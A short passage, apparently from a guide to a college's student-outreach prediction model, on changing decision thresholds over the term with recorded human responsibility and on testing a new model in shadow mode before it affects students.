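The harm from each kind of error can also change. Fu and colleagues point out that a missed need matters more near a deadline, and that an interruption matters less to someone who is visibly stuck. The college could use one threshold in September and another in the week before exams, as long as somebody is responsible for choosing each one and recording the reason.

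Before switching to a new model, the staff can run it in shadow mode for a few weeks. It reads the same records as the old model, but the adviser doesn't see its replies. The staff can then rescale its figures and count how many names would change before any student gets a different call.
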